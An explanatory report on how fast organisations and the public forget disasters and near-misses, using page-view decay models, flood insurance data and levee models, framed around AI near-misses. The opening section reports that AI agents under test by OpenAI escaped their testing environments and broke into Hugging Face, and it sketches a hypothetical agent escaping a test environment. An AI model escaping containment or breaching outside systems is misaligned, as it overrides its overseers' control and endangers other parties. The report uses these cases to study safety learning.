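# How fast institutions forget AI near-misses, and what slows the forgetting

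## What counts as a near-miss, and how forgetting is measured

Institutional forgetting is the gradual loss of what an organisation learned from a dangerous event. A flood, a plane crash or a bank failure usually brings attention, then some new caution and often new rules, which all tend to weaken over time. Researchers have studied this mostly in hazards much older than artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, the question is how long people behave differently after a system nearly causes serious harm.

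In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing them. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were escaping their testing environments.

### Incidents, near-misses and institutional memory

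An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late safeguard. An event can be both. If an agent escapes its test environment and an engineer stops it before it does damage, the agent has broken a safety limit and could have caused serious harm.

Official definitions draw the line elsewhere. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes that an "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an "AI hazard". That category would include most near-misses, but it also covers mere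 circumstances, such as a badly secured system that nobody has yet attacked. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both harm and "near harm".

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries monitor near-misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. This makes forgetting hard to measure, because without a record of the event and the first response to it, there is no baseline.

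Institutional memory is what an organisation still knows and acts on from past events, held in its people, records, rules and routines. An archived accident report that no engineer consults before a launch hardly counts, because the organisation no longer acts on it.

### Four things that fade

Asking how fast the lesson of a near-miss faded makes little sense without specifying what is being measured. Suppose an AI lab's agent comes within minutes of leaking customer data. Newspaper readers may move on within a fortnight, while the lab's engineers may still rate a repeat as likely a year later. The lab may move the extra reviewer it hired to another team at the next budget round, but the new procedure may stay in the handbook for a decade.

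Public attention is the easiest to measure because researchers can count page views, searches or news articles. To measure belief about risk, they need surveys, ideally ones that ask the same people the same question several times. They can measure behaviour with counts such as the number of flood insurance policies in force or the number of staff who work on safety. For a written rule, they need to track both its text and its enforcement, since either can change without the other.

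Awareness of a danger and caution about it can diverge for reasons other than how fast each fades. In risk compensation, people may know that a danger exists and still take more risk because a safeguard makes them feel safer. The levee effect is the version seen in flood protection. Protection stops the frequent small floods, so people feel safe and build more, and the rare large flood does more damage. Inside organisations, a related problem is normalisation of deviance, in which staff come to accept a known departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed from it so far. Near-misses can reinforce this habit, since each one ends without a disaster.

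### Decay curves and half-lives

Two curves recur in measurements of fading. In exponential decay a quantity loses the same share of what remains in every unit of time:

S(t) = S(0)·e^(−λt)

Here S(t) is the response left after time t, and λ is the memory loss rate. The memory half-life T is the time the response takes to fall to half its starting size. Setting S(T) equal to S(0)/2 gives e^(−λT) = 1/2, so T = 0.693/λ, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A loss rate of 0.1 a year gives a half-life of about seven years, and the second halving takes as long as the first.

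In power-law decay, S(t) is proportional to t^(−α). Fading slows with age, and each doubling of the elapsed time reduces attention by the same proportion. With α = 0.3, attention drops by about 19% between day 10 and day 20, and by another 19% between day 20 and day 40. The curve has no single half-life: attention takes until roughly day 100 to fall to half its day-10 level, and until roughly day 1,000 to halve again.

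Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, joined the two curves in one formula:

S(t) = C1·e^(−βt) + C2·t^(−α)

S(t) is now the number of views of a Wikipedia article t days after the peak, divided by the number at the peak. C1 and C2 set the sizes of the two parts, β is the loss rate of the fast part, and α controls the decline of the slow part. The formula is based on the assumption that there are two groups of readers. Some arrive out of passing interest, independently of one another, and their views decline exponentially. Others have a lasting interest and influence each other, and their views decline as a power law. The team had only total views, so it could not observe either group directly.

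The data came from English Wikipedia articles on events between July 2015 and June 2020. Igarashi and colleagues tracked each article's views for only 300 days to exclude any rise around the anniversary. The β, α and switching days below are their medians, and the half-lives are calculated from β.

| Event type | Events fitted | β (per day) | Half-life of the fast part (days) | α | Switch to slow decay (days after peak) |
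|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 34 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 10 |
| Deaths of notable people | 8,684 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 11 |
| Aviation accidents | 43 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 10 |
| Mass murders | 37 | 0.41 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 11 |
| Terrorist attacks | 123 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 11 |

For aviation accidents the sum is 0.693/0.45, or about a day and a half. The fast part loses some 36% of what is left each day, and after ten days only about 1% of it remains. The switching point is the moment at which the slow part overtakes the fast one, so total views at that stage stand at around 2% of the fast part's starting size. (This is rough: medians of separate parameters need not describe any actual crash.)

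The results are strikingly similar across five quite different kinds of event, but Igarashi and colleagues filtered their data in a way that matters a good deal for near-misses. They dropped every event whose article peaked below 1,000 views, or peaked five or more days after the event, which cut the aviation accidents from 107 to 43. They therefore measured how attention fades after a burst, and many near-misses never get a burst of attention.

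Other work on air crashes found a similar pattern. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, fitted three straight segments, on a logarithmic scale, to the 50 days of Wikipedia page views after each crash's peak. The first, steep segment typically ended after 3 to 10 days in both the English and Spanish editions. In English, peak attention rose with the death toll only for crashes that killed more than about 40 people. How fast attention faded had no significant correlation with deaths. The study defines "half-life" as the reciprocal of the slope. With natural logarithms, that is the time in which views fall to 37% of their starting level, and a true half-life is about 0.69 times as long.

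News coverage seems to fade over a similar period. In *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) gathered 126,602 articles from the weeks around 12 American disasters and attacks. Counting from the event, average coverage peaked on day 5 and was back at its baseline after day 10. Coverage continued at that baseline of about 3% of articles a day, which is close to what an even spread over the 38-day window would give.

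### The slow part is where the models disagree

The choice of formula for forgetting hardly matters in the first two weeks, but it matters a lot after that. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) uses a power law plus a constant, S(t) = a·t^(−b) + c, where the constant is a lasting level of mentions that the person had built up while alive. Averaged over 2,362 series, the fading power-law term dropped below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

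When Igarashi and colleagues ran this power law plus a constant on their own data, it did slightly better than their two-phase formula for deaths of notable people and for mass murders. Theirs did slightly better for earthquakes, aviation accidents and terrorist attacks. For aviation, the two-phase formula accounted for a median 85% of the variation in views, against 81% for the power law plus a constant. In the long run, a pure power law keeps falling toward zero, if ever more slowly, while one with a constant added levels off above zero. Less than a year of daily data isn't enough to show which is right, so extending either curve to a decade means making an assumption about the tail.

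Igarashi and colleagues also tested a biexponential model, the sum of two exponential curves, which came out of research on a scale of years. It has the clearest account of where memory sits. Scholars of collective memory distinguish communicative memory, which people keep alive by talking, from cultural memory, which they keep in texts, monuments and rites. In the model, talk (u) dies out at rate p and turns into records at rate r, and attention to the records (v) fades at rate q:

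du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

If there is an amount N of talk at the start and no records, total attention u + v is:

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) · [(p − q)·e^(−(p + r)t) + r·e^(−qt)]

Researchers fitted this model to citations of scientific papers and patents and to the online attention that old songs, films and athletes still receive. Talk lasted about 5.6 years for music and 20 to 30 years for athletes' biographies. The figure for a plane crash is about ten days, so forgetting has no single natural speed. The speed depends on what people are remembering and how researchers measure it.

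For an organisation, the interesting quantity is r. If r is zero, meaning nothing gets written down, the formula becomes N·e^(−pt) and the memory is lost when people stop talking about what happened. If staff write it down while they are still talking about it, some memory remains and fades at the slower rate q. Nobody fitted the model to organisations, so it is only a way of thinking about them.

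### Memory that comes back

None of these formulas has a term for revival, although revival is common. A reminder is anything that revives memory without a new disaster, such as an anniversary, a drill, a report or an inspection. In Igarashi and colleagues' data, views of the article on the actor Alan Rickman rose again about 365 days after his death.

New disasters also renew attention to old ones. *The memory remains* (García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, 2017) measured traffic to Wikipedia articles about old air crashes in the week after a new one. When a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the Alps in March 2015, readers turned to the article on a 2001 American Airlines crash in New York, though no link joined the two pages. For the 11 largest recent events, the articles on the new events drew 7.4 million views, and older articles gained an estimated 10.5 million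 beyond their usual traffic, a ratio of 1.42 (± 0.26). Without hyperlinked pairs, the ratio was 0.96. The effect weakened sharply with the age of the older crash over the first 45 years.

In that study, older events in which nobody died gained more views, about 1,100 on average, than events with around 20 deaths, which gained about 160. The likely reason is that events without deaths get a Wikipedia article only if they are remarkable in some other way, like the 1940 collision over Brocklesby in Australia, in which two aircraft locked together in mid-air and still landed safely. Ordinary close calls are not in the data, so the finding doesn't show that near-misses in general are remembered well.

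### What page views leave out

Researchers use page views partly because they are plentiful, daily and easy to compare, but page views measure only attention. *Measuring Time-Horizon Engagement Effectiveness* (2026) notes that its searches on debunked claims lead to endorsement, fact-checking and parody alike, so search traffic doesn't show what anyone believes. Views of an English article also reflect an English-reading audience, and readers may split between several articles on one event, as *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) notes. A falling total may not mean that anyone lost interest. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) followed the same users of the social network Bluesky through a new crisis and found that apparent shifts in collective attention can come from changes in who takes part.

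Counts from AI incident databases don't solve the problem. The number of press reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of media attention, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), partly because volunteers stop adding reports when they run out of time. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of incidents reflects people's willingness to report as well as how widespread AI systems are and how much harm each use causes.

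The larger gap is between attention and rules. A required review, meaning an inspection, audit or reassessment that law or contract demands at set times whether or not anything has gone wrong, can remain effective long after the public has forgotten why anyone wanted it. A rule can also stay unchanged on paper after the inspectors have gone or exemptions have become routine, and that failure is harder to spot from outside. A half-life for the wording of a single rule would mean very little, because the text stays whole until somebody amends or repeals it, but the number of inspections each year and the number of staff who do them can both halve.

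## Flood memory in Bohemian villages and US insurance records

Page views show how long people keep reading about a disaster. For floods, there is also evidence of what people do afterwards, such as how far above a river they build and whether they keep paying for insurance. This evidence goes back nine centuries in the Czech lands, and in the United States it covers every policy sold under the federal flood insurance programme.

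### New villages after great floods

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied where people in what is now the Czech Republic founded towns and villages. They chose seven extreme floods (1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845) on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, looking for flows above 4,000 cubic metres a second (about 145 is normal). They gathered founding dates from written records and archaeology for 1,293 settlements that appeared in the 25 years before one of these floods or the 50 years after it.

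For each settlement, they measured how high its centre stood above the normal level of the nearest watercourse. They counted 25 years as a generation. They used the Vltava basin as the test area and the rest of the country as the control.

In the generation after a flood, people founded settlements higher up than in the generation before it. In the second generation, the height fell back to roughly the old level, and a larger sample that ran to the fourth generation showed no further trend. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the heights significantly better than a straight line (p = 0.015). Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses. Chroniclers had recorded the floods, but their records made no visible difference to where people built once the witnesses had died.

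If floods on the Vltava taught people to build higher, the elevation of new settlements should have risen most in the Vltava basin, but it rose much more in the control area outside it. Fanta and colleagues answer that many of these floods struck Central Europe as a whole, including much of the control area, and that settlements there had started out lower. That is plausible, but it leaves the study without an unflooded region for comparison. Anything else that led people across the country to build new villages higher for a few decades would look the same in the data.

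Height above the nearest stream is also only a rough guide to danger. A more direct measure is the share of new settlements on land that would be covered by a 100-year flood, one with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Maps of that land exist only for the main rivers. Among the 252 settlements they cover, the share in flood zones did not differ significantly before and after floods (p = 0.505), but the trends over the centuries did differ. The share founded in flood zones just before each flood rose from the third flood onward, while the share founded there afterwards stayed flat or fell slightly. Fanta and colleagues take this as a sign of caution after floods, though they also note that a growing population was running out of safe land. In the 17th to 19th centuries, about 10 to 15% of new settlements were in flood zones even after major floods.

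However, the settlements that people founded after floods in the Vltava basin stood progressively higher over the centuries, which might suggest that each generation passed on some memory of flooding. But later settlers may simply have been moving into the hills.

In nearly every period, real settlements were closer to water than random points on unoccupied land. People needed water every day, while an extreme flood came once in several generations. As Fanta and colleagues acknowledge, the witnesses' grandchildren may have remembered the flood and still preferred to live by the river. A village's location on the bank therefore doesn't show whether its founders had forgotten the flood or accepted the risk to be near water.

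### Insurance as a measure of belief

Insurance records get around part of this problem, because a household gains only protection by renewing a policy. The US National Flood Insurance Program, set up in 1968, sells one-year policies, so the number of policies soon reflects changes of mind. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) combined the number of policies in each community and year with the dates of 643 floods between 1990 and 2007 that led the president to declare a disaster. Gallagher counted a community as hit if the government had paid at least one claim for damage to public property there. The main estimate covers 10,841 communities, according to a London School of Economics summary (LSE 2014).

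The design depends on premiums staying fairly stable. If they had jumped after a flood, a later fall in sales might mean only that people could no longer afford the cover. The federal programme set its rates nationally, for about ten types of flood zone, and did not raise them for a house that had flooded. Over the ten years from 1996, real rates rose by an average of 0.61% a year for newer buildings and 1.49% for older ones. Gallagher also had to assume that the flood risk stayed constant, but a statistical test found no sign that a flood in one year changed the chance of another the next year. With prices nearly fixed and the risk unchanged, a change in purchases should reflect a change in what people believed about the risk.

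The estimating equation is:

ln(take-up in community c, year t) = Σ β(τ)·W(c,τ) + α(c) + γ(s,t) + ε(c,t)

Take-up is the number of policies per person. W(c,τ) equals 1 if year t falls τ years after a flood in that community, and β(τ) is roughly the percentage change in take-up compared with the year before the flood. α(c) accounts for the community's permanent features, such as its geography, and γ(s,t) accounts for whatever happened across its state in that year. ε is the remaining random variation.

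Take-up of flood insurance was flat in the years before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the year after at 9% above its starting level, so a town with 100 policies would have gone to about 109. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from its starting level. The cost of the flood made little difference to the response. New flood defences are unlikely to explain the decline, because take-up rose and fell in the same way when a community flooded again, and most large flood-control projects were complete by 1980.

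*Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (2022) reanalyzed the data with a different statistical method, following the effect of a single flood for 15 years, and also found a surge and then a steep decline. The surge was larger for more recent floods. It did not vary significantly with how often a county had flooded since 1958, although another flood would presumably be less surprising in a county that had flooded often.

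Gallagher also found that in communities that had not flooded but shared a local television market with a place that had, insurance take-up rose by about 3%, a third of the response in flooded places, and the effect lasted about six years. Local stations in markets with a disaster flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Some of these markets are very large, with the one around Minneapolis stretching more than 400 miles, but distance from the flood within a market made no difference to the response. People also did not react more strongly when the flood struck the county whose past floods most resembled their own, though such a flood would have been the most informative about their own risk.

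### Why a full record would not fade this way

Buying insurance after a flood is not irrational in itself. Someone who sees the river flood again has reason to think floods slightly more likely than before. Economists describe this with Bayesian learning, in which a person starts with a belief and revises it after each observation by the rules of probability. In the version Gallagher tested, a homeowner with t years of records that contain S floods estimates the yearly chance of a flood, p, as:

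E[p] = (S + α)/(t + α + β)

α and β represent the homeowner's belief before seeing any records. If α is 1 and β is 9, the homeowner starts by guessing that the chance of a flood in any year is 10%. Say the town has had five floods in 50 years. If it floods in year 51, the estimate becomes 7/61, or 11.5%. If it stays dry, the estimate becomes 6/61, or 9.8%. The estimate is therefore a sixth higher after a flood than after a dry year. Ten more dry years lower the two figures to 7/71 and 6/71, but the first is still a sixth higher. Further floods would narrow that gap only slowly, because a homeowner who uses the full record gives a flood from ten years ago the same weight as one from last year.

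In the insurance data, take-up jumps after a flood and then falls back. When Gallagher simulated the learning model with the history of disaster floods since 1958, it generally predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. The fit improved when older floods counted for less, with a flood k years ago given a weight of δ^k, where δ is below 1. If δ is 0.8, for example, a flood from nine years ago counts 13% as much as a new one.

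A model that discounts older floods describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. People may forget old floods, or wrongly think they reveal little about the present. They may also judge the danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call availability bias. The television result fits availability bias well, since people responded to seeing a flood and paid little attention to whether a similar one could happen to them.

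### When the witnesses move away

This assumes that the same people still live there. Gallagher's records count policies by community, so a household that lets its policy lapse looks the same as one that sells to a buyer who never insures. A town can therefore lose its memory of a flood because residents move away, even if none of them forget it.

Gallagher tested whether turnover could produce the pattern by building a model in which people knew only about floods that had happened since they arrived. Tax records showed an average migration rate of 5.5% a year. At that rate, a model that did not discount old floods was often compatible with the data, although the best fit always included some discounting.

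The direct evidence that newcomers dilute flood memory is mixed. In communities that grew between 1990 and 2007, insurance take-up rose after a flood and then fell back quickly, while in shrinking communities it stayed close to its new level, which fits the idea. But when Gallagher sorted counties by how many people moved in each year, the difference between high and low migration was not statistically significant. Growing communities also differ from shrinking ones in many other ways.

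Departures seem to explain only part of the fading effect on insurance. If 5.5% of households leave each year, about 60% of those that saw a flood would still live in the county nine years later, by which time the effect was undetectable. This rate counts only moves between counties, so houses change hands faster. The American Economic Association (2016), in its summary of the study, notes that new residents are not necessarily forgetting, since they have no personal memory of the flood.

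Reminding staff might help if they have forgotten an accident, but newcomers have to be told about it for the first time. Witnesses can also leave quickly. If an employer replaced a random 20% of its staff every year, half the witnesses to an accident would be gone in about three years.

### Insurance that disaster aid required

Some people bought insurance after a flood because the federal government requires households that accept certain disaster grants to keep flood insurance for at least three years. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, tried to separate these buyers from the rest, using policies from 2001 to 2010 in all Atlantic and Gulf Coast states.

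A hurricane in the previous year raised net purchases of flood insurance by 7.2%, but the effect was gone three years after the storm. After Kousky accounted for policies that came with disaster aid, voluntary purchases had risen by only 1.5%. Roughly four-fifths of the apparent learning was therefore due to aid requirements, and the timing fits, since people's cover ended when they were no longer obliged to hold it.

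This weakens the case for reading Gallagher's 9% as a change in belief. Gallagher calculated that 97% of flood insurance was bought by choice, but that figure accounts only for the law requiring some mortgage holders to buy cover, not for the separate requirement on aid recipients. Still, a three-year requirement can't easily explain an effect that lasted nine years. It is even less able to explain the television result, because people outside the declared disaster counties did not qualify for the aid. Their 3% rise is smaller than the 9%, but it is probably the study's cleanest measure of belief.

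A later study's findings fall between the two. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, restricted their estimates to places where insurance was voluntary. They found that insurance adoption rose 7% in the year after a flood disaster, but the effect was gone after five years. It faded sooner in inland states and was substantially larger if the same place had also flooded the year before.

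### Hurricane Sandy, on both sides of a line

Gallagher's data did not show which policies were inside the mapped 100-year flood zone. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, could make that distinction for New York, which Hurricane Sandy hit in October 2012. The storm flooded 87% of the houses in the zone and 32% of those within 250 metres of its edge. Before Sandy, areas mostly inside the zone had about 76 policies per 100 buildings, compared with about 26 in areas mostly just outside it.

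The figures below are the estimated numbers of extra policies in a census tract (a neighbourhood-sized unit of the US census) that lies entirely within one of the two areas.

| Period | Inside the flood zone | Within 250 metres outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 290 | 94 |
| 2014 | 132 | 85 |
| 2015 | 133 | 90 |
| 2016–2021 (yearly average) | 28 (not significant) | 67 |

The rise had almost disappeared inside the zone after three years, but most of it remained just outside when the data ended in 2021, nine years after the storm. Petkov and Ortega describe the effect outside the zone as lasting a decade or more, which is slightly longer than they observed. They repeated the contrast in the published version, *Learning from experience* (2025).

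The aid requirement again explains part of this. Inside the zone, 123 of the 290 extra policies in 2013 were group policies, a cheap kind that comes with disaster relief, and in the next two years these made up about two-thirds of the rise. When the group policies expired, households that wanted to stay insured had to buy ordinary cover at a much higher price, and most didn't. Much of the rest of the 2013 surge probably came from people with government disaster loans, who must show they are insured when they borrow and typically drop the cover after a year.

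Homeowners outside the zone had no such obligation. Nearly all the extra policies there were a type sold only outside flood zones, for homes with few past claims, at about $400 a year. The rise was also closely tied to actual flooding, and take-up hardly changed where no nearby houses had flooded. Petkov and Ortega found no clear effect on these homeowners from the city's new draft flood maps of 2013.

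They argue that people outside the line learned something new from the storm. Those inside already knew that they lived in a flood zone, and three-quarters of them were insured, so they had less to learn from Sandy. Their neighbours had probably thought themselves safe until the water came in. This is a reasonable account, and it would mean that people remember a surprise for longer than a confirmation. But the two groups also faced different prices, and Gallagher's argument from stable prices doesn't apply inside the zone. The cheap policies there expired just as the rise disappeared, so households may have been as frightened as their neighbours but unable to pay.

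If the two sides of the line differ this much elsewhere, a national average that mixes them would fade at a rate between the two. This may partly explain why Gallagher's nine years is so much longer than Kousky's three.

Policy counts have since become harder to interpret as a measure of belief. In late 2021 the programme began pricing each property separately, and the cheap policies outside the flood zone are no longer widely available. Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025) found in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* that the reform reduced the number of existing policies by 5 to 13%, depending on how much premiums rose. Anyone repeating Gallagher's study on the years after 2021 would have to separate that decline from any caused by forgetting.

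### House prices

Buyers who worry about floods should offer less for a house by the river, so a discount that shrinks in the years after a flood would also suggest fading memory. *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does* (2025) starts from the idea that repeated floods build memory and single floods do not. The study sorted Italian regions into three equal groups by the number of floods each had between 2000 and 2023, regardless of severity. As its title indicates, house prices were lowered by a history of flooding rather than by a single flood.

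On that evidence, a single flood does not lower prices, so there is no discount to fade. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that the insurance response was larger after two floods in a row. But regions that flood often are also more dangerous, so buyers who pay less there may be pricing the actual risk correctly without remembering any particular flood. The flood count is also crude, since eight of the 12 floods listed for Veneto were probably high tides in Venice.

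Written warnings have an uncertain effect on home prices. Gallagher cites a price gap between similar homes inside and outside the 100-year flood plain as a sign that most buyers know where the boundary is. But Petkov and Ortega recount that after Hurricane Sandy, two teams of economists reached opposite conclusions about whether New York's draft flood maps had lowered the value of homes they added to the flood zone.

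### From years to half-lives

Water planners already use the term "flood memory half-life". Inkstain's 2011 piece of that name quotes the Public Policy Institute of California, a research organisation, which applied the phrase to the way people's sense of risk declines after a disaster. Insurance cover in California peaked soon after the 1997 floods and then fell.

The insurance studies report when an effect became undetectable, which is later than the point at which it had halved. Getting from one to the other takes two assumptions. The first is that the response decays exponentially. The second is a value for r, the share of the response that is left when researchers can no longer detect it. If that happens after t years, the half-life is:

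T = t·ln 2/ln(1/r)

With 10% left, T is about 0.30 times t. Nine years then becomes a half-life of 2.7 years, and three years becomes 0.9.

| Response | Years until undetectable | Half-life if 5% is left | Half-life if 10% is left | Half-life if 30% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded communities across the US | 9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Unflooded communities in the same TV market | 6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
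| Flood disasters where insurance was voluntary | 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Coastal hurricanes, and Sandy inside the flood zone | 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Raising r from 5% to 30% makes every half-life two and a half times as long. There is no natural value for r, because what researchers can detect depends on how precise their estimates are. If the margin of error around Gallagher's figures were two percentage points, a 9% rise would become undetectable once only 22% of it was left, and the half-life would be 4.1 years. With a larger sample, researchers could have tracked the same decline for longer, and memory would have looked more durable.

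The assumption can be checked for Sandy because Petkov and Ortega report the size of the response in later years. Inside the flood zone, the average for 2016 to 2021 is just under 10% of the 2013 peak, so the assumption happens to be about right there. The response also fell below half within a year of the peak, which agrees with the half-life of 0.9 years. But it then held steady for a year and dropped when the aid requirement ended, which doesn't fit an exponential curve. Just outside the zone, the fall from 94 extra policies to an average of 67 implies a half-life of about 11 years. The same calculation with policies per building gives 29 years, and the margins of error are wide enough to include no decline at all.

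Another check is how long people keep a policy, whatever their reason for buying it. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, reported figures from the economist Howard Kunreuther on the 841,000 policies that the federal programme newly issued in 2001. After one year 73% were still in force, after four years a third, and after eight years a fifth, so half had lapsed after about two and a half years. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, put the median tenure at two to four years, in high-risk and low-risk areas alike. People who had made a small claim tended to keep their policies longer, while those with very large claims let them lapse sooner.

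The rate at which these policies ended slowed over time. Their half-life was about 2.7 years between the first and fourth years, and 5.4 years between the fourth and eighth. This resembles the slowing curves that researchers fit to page views, and it casts doubt on the exponential assumption behind the table. The slowdown probably reflects a mixture of people, some of whom never meant to stay insured. Resources' *Who holds on to their flood insurance* found that close to 30% of the single-family policies in force in 2012 were more than six years old, but such a snapshot overrepresents long-held policies because the short-lived ones have already ended. The programme's data also can't separate people who moved house from people who stopped buying cover, so these half-lives reflect turnover as well as forgetting.

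A single national figure hides much local variation. Contreras et al. looked for abrupt shifts in each county's insurance purchases and concluded that flood memory may be considerably shorter, and vary more from place to place, than earlier studies had suggested.

The same calculation can be applied to the Bohemian villages, with more caution. Under exponential decay, the average response in the second 25 years is e^(−25λ) times the average in the first. If a return to roughly the old height means 10% of the rise remained, the half-life was about 7.5 years, and if 30% remained, it was about 14. Fanta and colleagues describe a different pattern, in which villagers stay cautious while the witnesses are alive and stop when they die. The village heights fit both patterns because there is only one data point every 25 years.

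## Levees and the sense of safety they create

After a flood, the Bohemian villagers built higher up and American households bought insurance. Many communities instead build a levee, an embankment that keeps river water off the land behind it. Levees in the United States protect 21.3 million people and property worth $2.85 trillion, according to *Levees and levies* (Fan, 2025). Levees make floods rarer, so the people behind them go longer without seeing one.

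Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, credit the idea of the levee effect to geographer Gilbert White's *Human Adjustments to Floods* (1945). They describe a shift from frequent floods on farmland to rare but potentially catastrophic floods in cities and industrial areas.

In rough outline, the population of Occhiobello, a town on the Po in northern Italy, grew as its levees rose. In 1951 a levee failed, and the flood interrupted that growth much more drastically than the Second World War had. Engineers then built higher levees, and the town began to grow again. One town can't show whether levees attracted people or a growing population demanded levees.

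### A model of a town beside a river

Di Baldassarre and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a town and its river affect each other. Trade makes the town grow faster the closer it is to the river. A flood can destroy some or all of the town. The town then raises its levees if the damage exceeded the cost of raising them and it can still afford the work. Levees leave the river less room, so the next high water rises further than it otherwise would.

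Each flood gives people a shock, S:

S = F if the town does not raise its levees

S = α·F if it does

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, people believe that the new levee has solved the problem, and at 1 it gives them no comfort at all. The shock adds to the town's memory of flooding, M, which then fades until the next flood:

dM/dt = −μM

μ is the memory loss rate, written as λ in the earlier formula for exponential decay.

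In the model, memory (M) determines where people build. A town D metres from the river moves away while M is above D/12,000 and drifts back once M falls below that. People in the model regard 12,000 metres as completely safe. Large towns move more slowly than small ones.

Suppose a flood destroys 40% of a town, so F = 0.4. Di Baldassarre and colleagues set α at 0.5 and μ at 0.05 a year, which gives memory a half-life of about 14 years. Memory starts at 0.4 if the town doesn't raise a levee and at 0.2 if it does, a difference equal to about 14 years of forgetting. After 20 years, e^(−0.05 × 20), or 37%, of each is left, about 0.15 without the raised levee and 0.07 with it.

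The levee also keeps out small floods, an effect this comparison omits. In a town without a levee, each small flood renews the town's memory. The table adds a small flood (F = 0.1) every ten years for that town, and the figures for those years are from just after the flood.

| Years after the large flood | No levee, no more floods | No levee, small flood every ten years | Levee raised, small floods kept out |
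|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

At the start, the town with small floods has twice as much memory as the town with a levee. It has four times as much after 20 years and ten times as much after 40. In a town 2 km from the river, people begin to move back toward the river when memory falls to 0.17. That takes less than four years with a levee, about 17 years without one if there are no more floods, and nearly 50 years without one if the small floods continue. These figures ignore any distance the town moves in the meantime. An AI safeguard that quietly blocks minor failures could affect a lab's memory in the same two ways.

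### What the simulations show

Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the model for 2,000 years on a hypothetical village called WetTown, which starts 2 km from the river with no levees and no memory of floods. They first varied only the cost of levees. When levees were too expensive, every high water flooded the town but did less damage. When levees were cheap, WetTown built them straight after its first flood and then had fewer floods, some of them catastrophic. At a price in between, the town flooded often, with less damage each time, until it could afford levees in about year 700. It then moved closer to the river, and its floods became rarer but sometimes catastrophic.

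Whether the levees were worth building depended on how quickly they wore down. The town with cheap levees grew the least of the three if its levees lost half their height in about 200 years, but the most if they lost only 5%, even though its rare floods were more severe. So in the model, a levee can produce the levee effect and still be a good investment.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues call the model an "educated hypothesis" and chose the values of α and μ for illustration, so its results are not evidence that real towns behave this way. They based their assumption that only floods build awareness partly on interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas. Of those interviewed, 90% named past experience as the main source of their awareness, and only 5% mentioned official information. The model's loss rate is also slow compared with the insurance records, where most estimated half-lives were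 under four years.

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues used a simpler version of the model in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015) to compare a "green" society, which responds to floods only by reducing the number of people in the floodplain, with a "technological" one that also raises levees. They assumed that flood levels would rise over time. The green society flooded more often and lost between 5 and 25% each time. The technological society had no damage from 1955 to 2045, then lost about 70% when water came over the levees in 2048. Faster forgetting made the technological society's losses larger. The highest memory loss rate they tried was 0.24 a year, a half-life of about three years, which is close to the insurance estimates.

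This version of the model has no α, so both societies remember a flood in proportion to what it destroyed, whether or not they raise a levee afterwards. The levee effect still appears, so in the model, stopping the small floods is enough to produce it, even if people take no comfort from a new levee.

The same work lists real places that seem to fit, such as New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. It also lists places with the opposite pattern, where a second flood soon after the first did less harm. For example, the 1995 Meuse flood caused much less damage than the 1993 flood, though the two were of similar size. These examples are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often either pattern occurs.

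Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014) conclude from their model that high trust in levees harms a town only when the town also has a short memory and a large appetite for risk. In *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, they varied towns' trust, memory and willingness to take risks, and ran 1,000 random flood histories for each combination. Floods ruined the towns that forgot quickly and trusted their levees completely. Towns that forgot almost nothing and had no trust in levees moved so far from the river that their economies shrank.

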